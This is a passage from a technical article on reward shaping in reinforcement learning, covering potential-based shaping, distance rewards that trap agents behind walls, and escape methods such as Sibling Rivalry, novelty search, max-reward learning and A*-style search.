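$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

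because every potential in between appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. If the agent carries on for ever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the order of the policies stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for all policies and not only the best ones, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is nearly optimal under the true one.

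In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) make the comparison with physics precise. The energy needed to move an object through a conservative force field, such as gravity, depends on where the object starts and ends, not on the route. They show that potential-based shaping has the same property once their version of calculus includes a discount factor.

The table compares the grid totals for $\Phi = -d$ with those of the other two schemes. It uses a discount factor of 0.99 and leaves out the true reward.

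| Behaviour, starting at (3,4) | Distance penalty | Progress bonus | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still for ever | −400 | 0 | 4 |
| Pace to (2,4) and back for ever | −450 | 49.7 | 4 |
| Walk to the goal | −19.3 | 4.3 | 4 |

In the last column all three behaviours earn exactly 4, the distance at the start. Walking earns the most in total because it also collects the true reward of 1 at the goal, which discounting reduces to 0.93 by the eighth move.

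Waiting in the trap gives a reward of $-0.99 \times 4 + 4$, or 0.04. The first step towards the opening gives −0.08, the second gives −0.30, and the third, into the opening, gives 0.90. So an agent that considers only its next reward gets stuck just as the greedy agent did, even though the best policy under the same reward is to leave.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar explain the odd payment for waiting by splitting the shaping reward in two. For straight-line distance, their split becomes

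$$F(s,s') = \bigl[d(s,g) - d(s',g)\bigr] + (1-\gamma)\,d(s',g)$$

The first part rewards progress and penalizes retreat. The second part is a small bonus on every move that grows with the agent's distance from the goal. This bonus can mislead anyone who adds up rewards without discounting. Over 324 moves, the length of an episode in their MiniGrid rooms, an agent standing in the trap would collect 12.96 in shaping rewards, while one that walked to the goal would collect 4.20. A designer who plots undiscounted totals during training could conclude that the stuck agent is doing better. The theorem covers only the discounted total, and only when the shaping formula and the agent's objective use the same $\gamma$.

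Dropping the allowance leaves the plain difference, $d(s,g)-d(s',g)$, as the reward. When $\gamma$ is below 1, this equals potential-based shaping minus $(1-\gamma)\,d(s',g)$. The shaping part can't affect the choice of policy, so the plain difference acts as a small distance penalty. Used without the true reward, it has the same break-even point as the distance penalty, about 0.44. At the discount factors designers normally use, the plain difference and potential-based shaping differ only slightly in a small room, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the plain difference.

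### What the theorem rules out

In the second half of the theorem, Ng and colleagues showed that a designer who can assume nothing about the environment must use the potential-based form to guarantee that an added reward won't change the best policy. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe, but adds no guidance.) Any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in some environment, though it may do no harm in the environment at hand.

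For example, if the progress bonus is 0.02 per unit instead of 1, and the goal is worth 1, then pacing forever is worth 0.995 and walking to the goal is worth about 1.02. Walking is therefore better, even though the bonus is still not potential-based. At 0.03 per unit, pacing is better again. To find the safe range, the designer must know the discount factor, the reward at the goal and the length of the walk. The theorem allows for this sort of assumption.

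Jenner and colleagues proved that having a map doesn't remove the restriction, at least if the shaping has to work for every possible true reward. They considered a designer who knows that certain moves are impossible, for example from a plan of the walls, but knows nothing else about how the environment responds to actions. Potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition, provided the agent can in principle choose between the states it could reach next. The 7×7 grid meets that condition because each neighbouring cell has its own action.

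The restriction loosens when the true reward is fixed as well. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that any non-trivial environment has shaping rewards that preserve the best policies but can't be written in the potential-based forms of earlier work. They require only that the actions that were best stay equally good and that the actions that were worse stay worse. Telescoping meets this requirement by making the total shaping reward independent of what the agent does, which is stricter than necessary.

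Forbes and colleagues turned this into a method that starts from any bonus and corrects it only where it would make a worse action look better or a better action look worse. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents need an extra bonus for exploring. Their method did better than the uncorrected exploration bonus, which earlier methods for making the bonus safe had failed to do. However, the correction requires the values of actions under the true reward, and the agent has only its own estimates of these, which are likely to be poor early in training, when guidance matters most.

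### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping can't change which policy is optimal, so it only affects how the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that this effect is the same as changing the agent's initial value estimates. The result applies to algorithms such as Q-learning, which keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move, the algorithm shifts that estimate towards the reward it received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state.

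Wiewiora compared a learner that starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards with one that starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives no shaping rewards. If both have the same experiences, they make identical corrections to their estimates, because the term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ enters the first learner's correction through the reward and the second's through the starting values of the two states. Their estimates therefore differ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in a state $s$. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between estimates within a state, and under these rules the two learners also behave the same way.

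In the trap, with $\Phi = -d$ and all other starting values at zero, the unshaped learner starts with an estimate of −4 for each of its four actions. Pushing against the wall moves the estimate for that action towards −3.96, while stepping down moves its estimate towards −4.08. The straight-line guess therefore leads the learner to prefer the wall after very little experience. If it always picks the action with the highest estimate, then once it has pushed against the wall it will do nothing else, because the estimate for pushing gradually rises towards 0 and the other three are no longer updated.

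The starting values rank the neighbouring cells wrongly, and they are all too low, since the true values lie between 0 and 1. Wiewiora warned that a learner with low starting values may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once, whereas a learner with high starting values needs only polynomial time in a deterministic environment. High starting values make the agent explore because each action it tries turns out worse than its starting value, which makes the untried actions look better.

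Adding a constant to the potential is one way to raise the estimates. With $\Phi = 10 - d$, the estimates in the trap start at 6. Pushing against the wall now lowers that action's estimate towards 5.94, so the agent tries something else. Stepping down has its estimate lowered further, towards 5.82, and the gap between the two estimates is the same as before. The constant changes how willing the agent is to explore, but the estimates still favour the wrong direction.

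Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, studied such shifts. They first gave an agent an ideal potential, the true value of every state, in an open grid of 25 by 25 cells. The agent still failed to settle on a good policy within 100,000 training steps when all its estimates started at −1 or at 1. It learned quickly when they started at 0, and more steadily at 0.01. Even an ideal potential therefore helped little when the agent's initial estimates didn't match it. They derived the constant that corrects the potential for this mismatch, so the designer doesn't have to change the initial estimates. This helps when the learner is a neural network, whose initial estimates are hard to set directly.

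They also show that no constant gets every sign right when the potential is continuous. If the potential is negative, as with $-d$, a small enough retreat earns a positive reward. At a distance of 4 and a discount factor of 0.99, any retreat shorter than about 0.04 does so. If the potential is positive, small advances earn a negative reward. Moves in the grid are usually much longer than that, and the main symptom there is the reward for standing still. A robot that takes many tiny steps would get rewards with the wrong sign more often.

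Knox's slides cite Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, as advising designers to put knowledge about good behaviour into the initial policy or initial values rather than the reward. Wiewiora's result means that, for learners of this kind, potential-based shaping is already consistent with that advice.

### Where the episode ends

The proof of the theorem removed $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ by letting the agent run forever. Most training episodes end, though, so the term remains and depends on the agent's final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is $1000\gamma$ for moving to the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for moving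 to the second. The agent therefore prefers the ending with no true reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in. The leftover term then disappears, so the shaping rewards again add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ and the theorem holds. The same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another episode.

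The rule is easy to apply at the goal, where $-d$ is already zero. It is less clear whether the rule should apply when a time limit cuts an episode short. Grześ applies it there too, as do Müller and Kudenko after him. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead keep the usual potential, on the grounds that the agent hasn't reached a real end. In their rooms the choice makes little difference, because $0.99^{324}$ is about 0.04 and the leftover term is small. In an episode of 50 moves the factor would be about 0.6, and the designer would need to consider the choice carefully.

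States that end the episode badly cause more trouble. Suppose again that the wall is lava and that dying earns a true reward of 0. The lava's potential has to be zero, so an agent that steps into it from (3,4) gets a shaping reward of $0 - (-4) = 4$. The best ordinary move in that part of the grid, from (2,4) to (3,4), earns 1.04. Dying therefore brings the largest immediate reward available, and it is available at (3,4), where straight-line distance leads the agent.

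Over a whole episode, the advantage disappears. An agent that walks to the goal from (3,4) also collects 4 in shaping rewards, plus the true reward, so the best policy still avoids the lava. But the agent can only discover this if it survives long enough to reach the goal at least once. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that a negative potential would increase deaths early in training, and their experiments supported this. A designer who wants the agent to fear lava has to build that into the true reward, because potential-based shaping can't add a lasting preference.

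A positive potential reverses the problem. With $\Phi = 10 - d$, the agent loses 6 by stepping into lava from (3,4), but it also loses 9 by stepping onto the goal from the next cell, and the true reward of 1 offsets little of that loss. The agent therefore learns at first to avoid every ending, including the goal.

Müller and Kudenko derive the range that avoids both problems. If the goal is worth 1, everything else is worth 0 and the learner's estimates start at 0, then the potential must lie strictly between 0 and 1 in every state from which an episode can end. In the grid, $\Phi = 1 - d/7$ satisfies this everywhere except at the goal, where the terminal rule sets it to zero. Stepping into the lava from (3,4) now gives a reward of −0.43, and stepping onto the goal gives 0.14, including the true reward, so both signs are right. However, waiting in the trap gives −0.004 and the first step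 towards the opening gives −0.022, so the immediate reward is still higher for waiting.

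## How learning gets stuck, and search methods that escape

Under potential-based shaping, the best policy for an agent at (3,4) is still to leave the trap, but the first step out earns less reward than waiting. An algorithm that learns from the agent's own attempts may get many examples of waiting and almost none of reaching the goal, and so learn to stay at the wall.

### What policy gradient reinforces

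*Policy gradient* methods, which include PPO, adjust the policy directly. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm compares each episode's total reward with the average. It makes the actions in above-average episodes more likely and those in below-average episodes less likely. It then discards the batch, and the agent collects a new one with the updated policy.

Suppose the agent in the 7×7 grid receives its reward at the end of each episode. The reward is 1 at the goal and minus the remaining straight-line distance anywhere else. Early in training, 30% of episodes end in the trap at (3,4), 0.1% end at the goal, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 20 near-side cells. The average reward is then about −5. An episode that ends in the trap receives −4, which is above average, so the algorithm reinforces the moves that led there. An episode that ends at the goal would be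 6 better than average, but a batch of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none.

After the update, more episodes end in the trap and the average rises towards −4. An agent that steps down from (3,4) and runs out of time at (3,2) now earns less than average, so the algorithm makes that step less likely. Fewer episodes reach the opening, so the data contain less and less evidence that it leads to the goal. Once 99% of episodes end in the trap, the average is about −4.01 and nearly every episode earns almost exactly that, so the algorithm has little to reinforce.

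Bigger batches help less than one might expect, because the imbalance remains even when the algorithm knows every average exactly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy that picks one output from a list. The policy has a score for each output, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the outputs have no features in common, the score of output $y$ changes at the rate

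$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the average reward. If each end position in the grid counts as one output, the trap's score initially grows at a rate of 0.30 and the goal's at 0.006. The goal's advantage over the average is six times as large, but its score grows 50 times more slowly because the policy so rarely reaches it. The goal's probability even falls, since the probabilities have to add up to 1 and the trap's score is rising much faster.

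### How long a middling reward can hold a policy

Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long. They consider one best output, one middling output and a set of bad ones, with a policy that initially produces the middling output far more often than the best. The probability of the best output keeps falling until the policy produces almost nothing but the middling one. The gradient nearly vanishes when a policy is that concentrated, so the probability of the best output recovers slowly.

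If the best output starts with probability $p$, training on the true reward takes time at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$, while training on a proxy that gives the middling output the lowest reward takes time at most proportional to $p^{-1}$. The difference between the two times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but the ratio of the two expressions grows slowly and is only about 3 when $p$ is one in a million. The theorem therefore guarantees that training on the true reward takes much longer in absolute terms, but not that it takes many times as long.

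In a numerical experiment, the best output had a reward of 1, the middling one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy stalled at the middling output, and it stalled for longer when the best output was rarer at the start. When the researchers lowered the middling output's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best output. The change made the reward less accurate but sped up learning of the true task.

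Errors in a reward can therefore be harmful, harmless or helpful, depending on what the policy currently does. In the grid, the harmful error is the fairly high reward for standing at the wall, where the true reward is zero. A wrong reward for the far corner at (1,7) does little harm as long as it stays below the average, because the algorithm already steers the agent away from there. Errors on the far side of the wall also matter little early in training, when the agent rarely gets there.

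Lowering the reward only at (3,4) would not be enough, because (3,3) and (3,5) are just 0.12 further from the goal and would become the new middling outputs. A sparse reward removes all middling outputs by giving every failure the same score. This helps only if the agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance.

The same question arises when training language models on tasks with several requirements. Shang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and another gave 1 only if it followed both. When one instruction was noticeably easier at the start, the partial-credit reward could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well.

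Partial credit sometimes helps. In some of the additional experiments, the model quickly learned both instructions with partial credit even though it failed with the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models that almost never succeeded at first did better when training began with partial credit and then switched to all-or-nothing. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses partial credit in a maze task, where half of the reward depends on how much closer to the goal a route ends. It measures closeness by path distance, so a dead end earns no extra credit for being near the goal in a straight line. But routes that stop halfway still earn a middling reward, and a policy could get stuck on them if it produced them much more often than complete routes.

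The theory also suggests a different way to evaluate *reward models*, which are learned proxies for human judgements of a language model's answers. The usual test counts how often the reward model ranks a worse answer above a better one. Shang and colleagues ignored these mistakes if the worse answer still scored below the language model's average. Across four language models and 13 reward models, their test was generally better at predicting which reward model would produce the best results, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

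The proofs assume a simple kind of policy, exact gradients and a single input with a one-shot choice of output. The main theorem also assumes that the outputs share no features. If raising the score of the middling output lowers that of the best one, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best output. If the two scores tend to rise together, the middling output may do no harm, and rewarding it can even be necessary. How the scores affect each other matters for navigation because the routes to the trap and to the goal begin with many of the same moves.

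An agent that makes a sequence of choices can also get stuck. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) describes a grid three cells wide, in which the agent moves up one row at every step and chooses only whether to go left, right or straight. The right-hand path starts with a penalty of 1 and later gives rewards of 15 and then 20. The left-hand path has no penalty but gives rewards of only 2 and then 5. The gradient vanishes when the agent always goes left, even though always going right yields about four times as much total reward. An agent that always goes left never visits most of the states on the right-hand path, so it gets little information about them from its own experience.

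### Traps with and without walls

Trott and colleagues call a local optimum *stable* if it has a basin of attraction, meaning a set of policies from which further training makes the agent's final positions converge on that optimum. They used two mazes to test whether distance rewards create stable local optima.

The point maze, where PPO got stuck in the top corridor, measures 10 by 10 units and has exactly one route between any two squares. The agent receives its own coordinates and the goal's, but not the positions of the walls. In the ant maze, a simulated four-legged robot has to get from one end of a U-shaped corridor to the other. One policy chooses an intermediate target every 20 steps, and another moves the legs to reach it. The goal is always at the far end, so the robot can't start with easy goals and work up to harder ones.

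| Method | Runs that found the goal in the point maze | Runs that found the goal in the ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with distance reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hindsight experience replay | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5, with low success rates |
| Curiosity bonus | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

*Sibling Rivalry* is the researchers' own method. Five runs per condition are too few to reliably rank the middle two methods in the table, but the first and last rows clearly differ.

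Another of their tasks has no walls but still has a trap. The agent moves around a 13×13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and has to reproduce a target picture by switching them on or off. The distance to the goal is the number of wrong pixels. The agent never has to increase this number, because it can always walk to a wrong pixel and correct it.

PPO with the distance reward still made no progress, even though the reward ranks individual moves correctly. If the target has 10 pixels on, switching a random pixel on the blank grid is right only 10 times in 169. Early in training, when the agent's switches are mostly random, switching therefore lowers the score on average. The agent soon learns not to switch anything, so it can't find out which switches help.

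Two other algorithms did learn the task. DQN estimates the value of each action and is forced to try random ones. It learned gradually, but only when it received the distance reward after every step instead of at the end. Hindsight experience replay learned quickly. A curiosity bonus failed, which suggests that variety alone isn't enough when the agent must also learn how its actions relate to the target.

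The same thing happened in a building task in the video game Minecraft, where the distance was the number of wrong blocks. The agent trained with the plain distance reward learned within about 1,000 episodes never to place a block, while the agent trained with Sibling Rivalry learned to build the target structures with high accuracy.

### Sibling Rivalry

Sibling Rivalry runs two attempts with the same policy, start and goal, and rewards each for ending away from the other. If an attempt ends at $s$ and its sibling at $\bar g$, its reward is

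$$r'(s,g,\bar g) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d(s,g) \le \delta\\ \min\bigl[0,\; -d(s,g) + d(s,\bar g)\bigr] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance that counts as reaching the goal. The sibling's end point acts as an "anti-goal". The method doesn't need to know where the traps are, because an agent that is getting stuck will often have a sibling in the trap.

The table applies the formula to the 7×7 grid, for an attempt whose sibling ended at (3,4).

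| Where the attempt ends | Distance to the goal | Distance to the sibling | Distance reward | Sibling Rivalry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,4), the trap | 4.00 | 0 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| (1,7), the far corner | 6.71 | 3.61 | −6.71 | −3.10 |
| (3,2), beside the opening | 4.47 | 2.00 | −4.47 | −2.47 |
| (4,2), the opening | 3.61 | 2.24 | −3.61 | −1.37 |
| (5,2), past the opening | 2.83 | 2.83 | −2.83 | 0 |
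| (7,4), the goal | 0 | 4.00 | 1 | 1 |

The trap earns more than the cell beside the opening under the distance reward, but it earns the least of any place in the table under Sibling Rivalry. The far corner still earns less there than the cells near the opening, so the agent gets some guidance from distance.

The added term disappears as the agent improves. Once most attempts reach the goal, the sibling usually ends there too, so $\bar g$ is close to $g$ and the two distances cancel. A failed attempt then earns about 0 and a successful one earns 1, which is the sparse reward.

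The algorithm also leaves some attempts out of training. It always learns from the attempt that ended further from the goal, but it learns from the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal or ended within a distance $\epsilon$, the *inclusion threshold*, of its sibling. This is because the closer attempt often ends near the trap, and learning from it would pull the policy in.

This threshold is the method's weak point. In the grid, a threshold of 2.5 would discard the attempt that got past the opening and ended at (5,2), because that is 2.83 away from where its sibling ended. Trott and colleagues tried every whole number from 0 to 10 in the point maze. At low values the agent explored too much and made slow progress towards the goal, while at high values it got stuck in the same corridor as with the plain distance reward. Values in between worked, and the main experiment used 5.

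They then varied the length of two simpler mazes. In a straight corridor, where distance is a good guide, the agent learned quickly at every threshold tested. In a U-shaped maze with long sides, almost every position is further from the goal than the trap is. The agent could still solve the longest version fairly well, but only with a carefully chosen threshold. The range of thresholds that worked shrank as distance became more misleading, so the method is hardest to tune on the problems that most require it.

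Sibling Rivalry also requires complete episodes between updates, and *SIBRE* (2020) notes that it works only with algorithms that learn from their current policy's attempts. When that study combined Sibling Rivalry with a reward for improving on past performance, the agent learned the two-dimensional maze faster. The siblings don't have to start in exactly the same place. With separately chosen starting points, learning was faster in the point maze and about as fast in the pixel task.

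*The Courage to Stop* (2025) later tested an agent that learns to end unpromising episodes early, including in three point mazes with a straight-line distance reward. In the last 50 episodes of each run, this agent avoided several dead ends and reached the target area. Stopping early leaves more of a limited training budget for other attempts, but it doesn't correct the reward.

### Searching for novelty

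Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed ignoring the distance to the goal altogether. Their *novelty search* is an evolutionary algorithm that favours robots whose behaviour differs from what came before. The novelty of a robot's behaviour $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

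The neighbours $\mu_i$ come from the current population and an archive of earlier novel behaviours. In the maze experiments, a robot's behaviour was its final position, and $k$ was 15. Once many robots have finished in the same dead end, another one that finishes there scores close to zero. A robot that finishes somewhere new scores well even if it is further from the goal.

The simulated robots had six sensors for nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. Evolution shaped the small neural networks that controlled them. The comparison method used the same algorithm but favoured robots that ended at a shorter straight-line distance from the goal, and a control method selected robots at random. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

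In the medium maze, dead ends lead close to the goal. In the hard maze, the search also has to pass through areas much further from the goal before it can succeed. Lehman and Stanley later added a version of the hard maze without two of its outer walls.

| Maze | Selection by distance | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
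| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for selection by distance. In the hard maze, distance was no more useful than random selection.

A common objection to novelty search is that a large space offers endless ways to be new, few of which lead to the goal. The maze without outer walls supports this objection, because a robot could always end somewhere new by wandering further into the empty area outside, without learning anything about the maze. Selection by distance did no better, so the result isn't a reason to return to it.

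The method's creators reply that novelty search doesn't need to cover every possible neural network, because many networks produce the same behaviour. They also argue that new behaviour soon requires skill. Once robots have crashed into all the nearby walls, they can only do something new by avoiding walls, and later by going through doors.

Lehman and Stanley tested whether a larger space of behaviours was itself a problem by describing each robot with 200 positions along its route instead of one, or 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the enclosed hard maze consistently, without a significant slowdown. When they described behaviour only by distance to the goal, it succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Under that description, a robot in a dead end looks identical to one on the right route if both are equally far from the goal. The information a description omits seems to matter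 more than how many numbers it contains.

In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, Velez and Clune tested the claim about skill by putting 50 robots that had solved the hard maze through novelty search into a larger, unfamiliar maze. These robots explored more of it than robots with random networks did. When evolution continued with novelty search, they also found the goal significantly faster in 10 of 14 locations.

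Robots that had solved the hard maze through selection by distance explored the new maze about as well as those from novelty search. The advantage of novelty search was that it produced such robots more reliably, since selection by distance needed 306 runs to produce 50 of them. The experiment is good evidence that novelty search isn't random, but weaker evidence that it scales, because both mazes were enclosed and the behaviour was still a position in two dimensions.

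Novelty search also doesn't reward improving a solution it has found. Lehman and Stanley suggested finding a rough solution with novelty search and then refining it with an ordinary objective. Later *quality-diversity* algorithms combine the two aims by keeping a collection of behaviours that are both different and good. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025) presents a version that learns which differences in behaviour to track, so the designer doesn't have to choose them. Deceptive mazes remain a standard test, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses pairs of them to study whether searches can share discoveries when the start, the goal or the walls differ.

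### Counting only the best reward

An agent that adds up its rewards pays a price for leaving a trap, because it gives up the reward it could have earned by staying. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, remove this price by having the agent maximise the largest discounted reward in an episode instead of the sum:

$$\hat G_t = \max\{r_t,\; \gamma r_{t+1},\; \gamma^2 r_{t+2},\; \dots\}$$

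One of their rewards is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the straight-line distance to the goal, so the reward at the goal is 1. In the 7×7 grid, each move spent at (3,4) gives about 0.018, while the first two steps towards the opening give 0.016 and 0.011. If the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, those two steps give it less reward than staying would. If it maximizes the largest single reward instead, it keeps the 0.018 whatever it does next, so leaving is at least as good as staying.

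For this to work, the policy must depend on the best reward so far as well as the agent's position. Earlier versions of the method left out the best reward and were correct only when the environment and the policy were both deterministic. Keeping the best reward removes the incentive to stay but doesn't guide the agent to the opening, so the agent still needs some random exploration to find it.

Rare successes may also have more effect on this kind of learner. Veviurko and colleagues tested learners on a row of five states, with a small reward in the middle and a reward of 1 in the last state. During training, they randomly ignored up to 90% of arrivals at the last state. The max-reward learner found the best policy much faster than the ordinary one when arrivals were rare. The largest reward gives a fixed target, whereas an ordinary value estimate depends on other estimates that are still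 changing.

They then compared several rewards in two mazes where the agent steers a ball. The sparse reward gave inconsistent results because the agent explored too little. The straight-line reward created local optima, especially in the maze with a single goal position, and its success depended heavily on the layout. A reward based on path distance worked better overall.

The researchers also made the path-distance reward sparser by giving it only in every second, third or fourth cell along the way. As the gaps grew, ordinary learners tended to settle in one of the rewarded cells, while the max-reward versions kept working. This shows that the max-reward versions can leave a local optimum. But the clearest maze results are for path distance, so they don't show that the method reliably overcomes a straight-line reward that points into a wall.

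The method did succeed with a reward based on straight-line distance in two tasks where a robot arm pushes or slides a puck to a target, while the ordinary version of the same algorithm failed completely in both. No wall blocks the way in these tasks, and Veviurko and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely the agent experiences success. Because the method maximises only the best reward the agent reaches, the agent has no incentive to save energy or avoid damage along the way unless the designer builds those aims into the reward for success.

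### Distance as a lower bound

Classical search algorithms also use straight-line distance but don't get permanently stuck behind a wall. They treat this distance as a lower bound on the length of the remaining route.

A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, plans a complete route on a map. For each cell $n$ that it has discovered, it computes

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

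where $g(n)$ is the length of the best route found so far from the start to that cell, and $h(n)$ is the estimated distance from there to the goal. It always continues from the cell with the lowest total. Staying near the trap doesn't make the total any lower, so other cells eventually get their turn.

From (3,4), A* begins with a total of 4. The cells above and below have totals of 5.12, the cell to the left 6, and the cell beside the opening 6.47. The opening has a total of 6.61, and once A* passes through it, the search continues on the far side. The shortest route has 8 steps. Of the grid's 43 open cells, A* has to examine the 13 with totals below 8 and at least one more before it reaches the goal.

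The route is guaranteed to be the shortest because $h$ never overestimates. If a shorter route existed, some unexplored cell on it would have a total below the length of the route A* found, and A* would have examined that cell first. An estimate that is far too low slows the search but doesn't change the length of the route. If the estimate could be too high, A* might return a longer route.

A* needs a map, or a model that predicts where each move leads, and it has to remember the cells it has discovered. Learning real-time A*, which Richard Korf introduced in 1990, needs much less planning. The agent looks only at the neighbouring cells and corrects its estimates as it moves. In cell $s$, it applies the update

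$$h(s) \leftarrow \max\Bigl(h(s),\; \min_{s'}\bigl[1 + h(s')\bigr]\Bigr)$$

and then moves to the neighbour $s'$ with the lowest value of $1+h(s')$.

At (3,4), the estimate starts at 4. The best neighbours are (3,3) and (3,5), each 4.12 from the goal, so the agent raises its estimate for (3,4) to 5.12 and moves to one of them. If it goes down, it walks through the opening and reaches the goal in 8 moves. If it goes up, it climbs to the top of column 3, comes back down column 2, and reaches the goal after 16 moves. On the way back, it does not re-enter (3,4) because its estimate there is now too high.

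The agent can't circle forever in a finite maze where the goal is always reachable. Suppose it did, and consider the cell with the lowest estimate among those it keeps visiting. The next cell's estimate is at least as high, so the update raises the first cell's estimate by at least 1. Such increases can't continue forever, because no estimate can rise above the true path distance.

The agent may have to revisit the same places many times before it gets away from the wall, as the estimate-correcting agent that Huntley and Bulitko tested did. The straight-line estimate can still cause a long detour, but it can no longer keep the agent stuck at the wall forever.

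The right true reward can help a reinforcement learner in a similar way. With a reward only at the goal, starting estimates of $-d$ are too low and can keep the learner at the wall. If the true reward is −1 per move, without discounting, the value of (3,4) is −8 and the starting estimate of −4 is too high. Pushing against the wall now lowers the estimate for that action towards −5, so the agent tries something else. This works best when the learner stores a separate estimate for each action in each cell. In a neural network, an update in one cell also changes the estimates in others, so the argument that rules out endless circling no longer applies.

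## Replacing straight-line distance with path distance or waypoints

Path distance gets a greedy agent out of the trap in the 7×7 grid. It is less clear how much path distance helps a learning agent, which doesn't follow the reward greedily and may not see the walls used to compute it.

### Rooms with one opening

In November 2026, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared straight-line distance with path distance in their nine-by-nine MiniGrid rooms, which are divided by a line of wall (SimpleCrossing) or lava (LavaCrossing) with an opening in it. They trained PPO agents for 3 million steps on the sparse reward, either alone or with one of several additions. The main additions were potential-based shaping with straight-line distance, the same shaping with path distance, and a bonus for straight-line progress. The agent has no memory and sees only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five patch of squares,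 so path distance gives it information about the map that it can't get from its own view.

The experiment has 160 runs, ten for each combination of task, view and reward. The researchers chose the main comparisons and statistical tests before the runs. Their main measure is the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training. It ranges from 0 for an agent that never succeeds to 1 for an agent that always succeeds from the start.

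| Task and view | Sparse | Straight-line potential | Path potential | Progress bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |

In the lava rooms, path distance beat straight-line distance with both views (p = 0.014 and 0.010, after correction for multiple comparisons). Its advantage over the sparse reward was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Straight-line distance made no detectable difference in these rooms. With the larger view, three of the ten straight-line runs never learned the task, compared with one sparse-reward run and no path-distance runs.

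Agents trained on the sparse reward soon learn to avoid the lava, and then mostly fail by running out of time. In 88% of those timeouts, they never crossed the line. They struggle to find the opening, and path distance guides agents to it. With the larger view, agents trained with path distance timed out before crossing the line in 6% of final test episodes, compared with 23% for those trained with straight-line distance.

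Straight-line distance misleads the agent relatively little in these rooms. The start and the goal are in opposite corners, so the shortest route is 12 steps wherever the opening is, and both distances favour the same moves until the agent is level with the opening. After that, straight-line distance still rewards steps along the lava towards the goal's corner, while path distance penalises them. A room where the agent had to start by walking away from the goal would probably show a larger difference between the two.

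Both potentials increased early deaths, as expected from the large shaping reward for stepping into lava. With the larger view, the agent died in 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps under the sparse reward, 28.9% under path distance and 53.3% under straight-line distance. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. Straight-line distance probably does worst because it keeps the agent beside the lava for longer. Lowering the potential in squares next to lava didn't help. The opening is next to lava, so this change also penalises the only way through.

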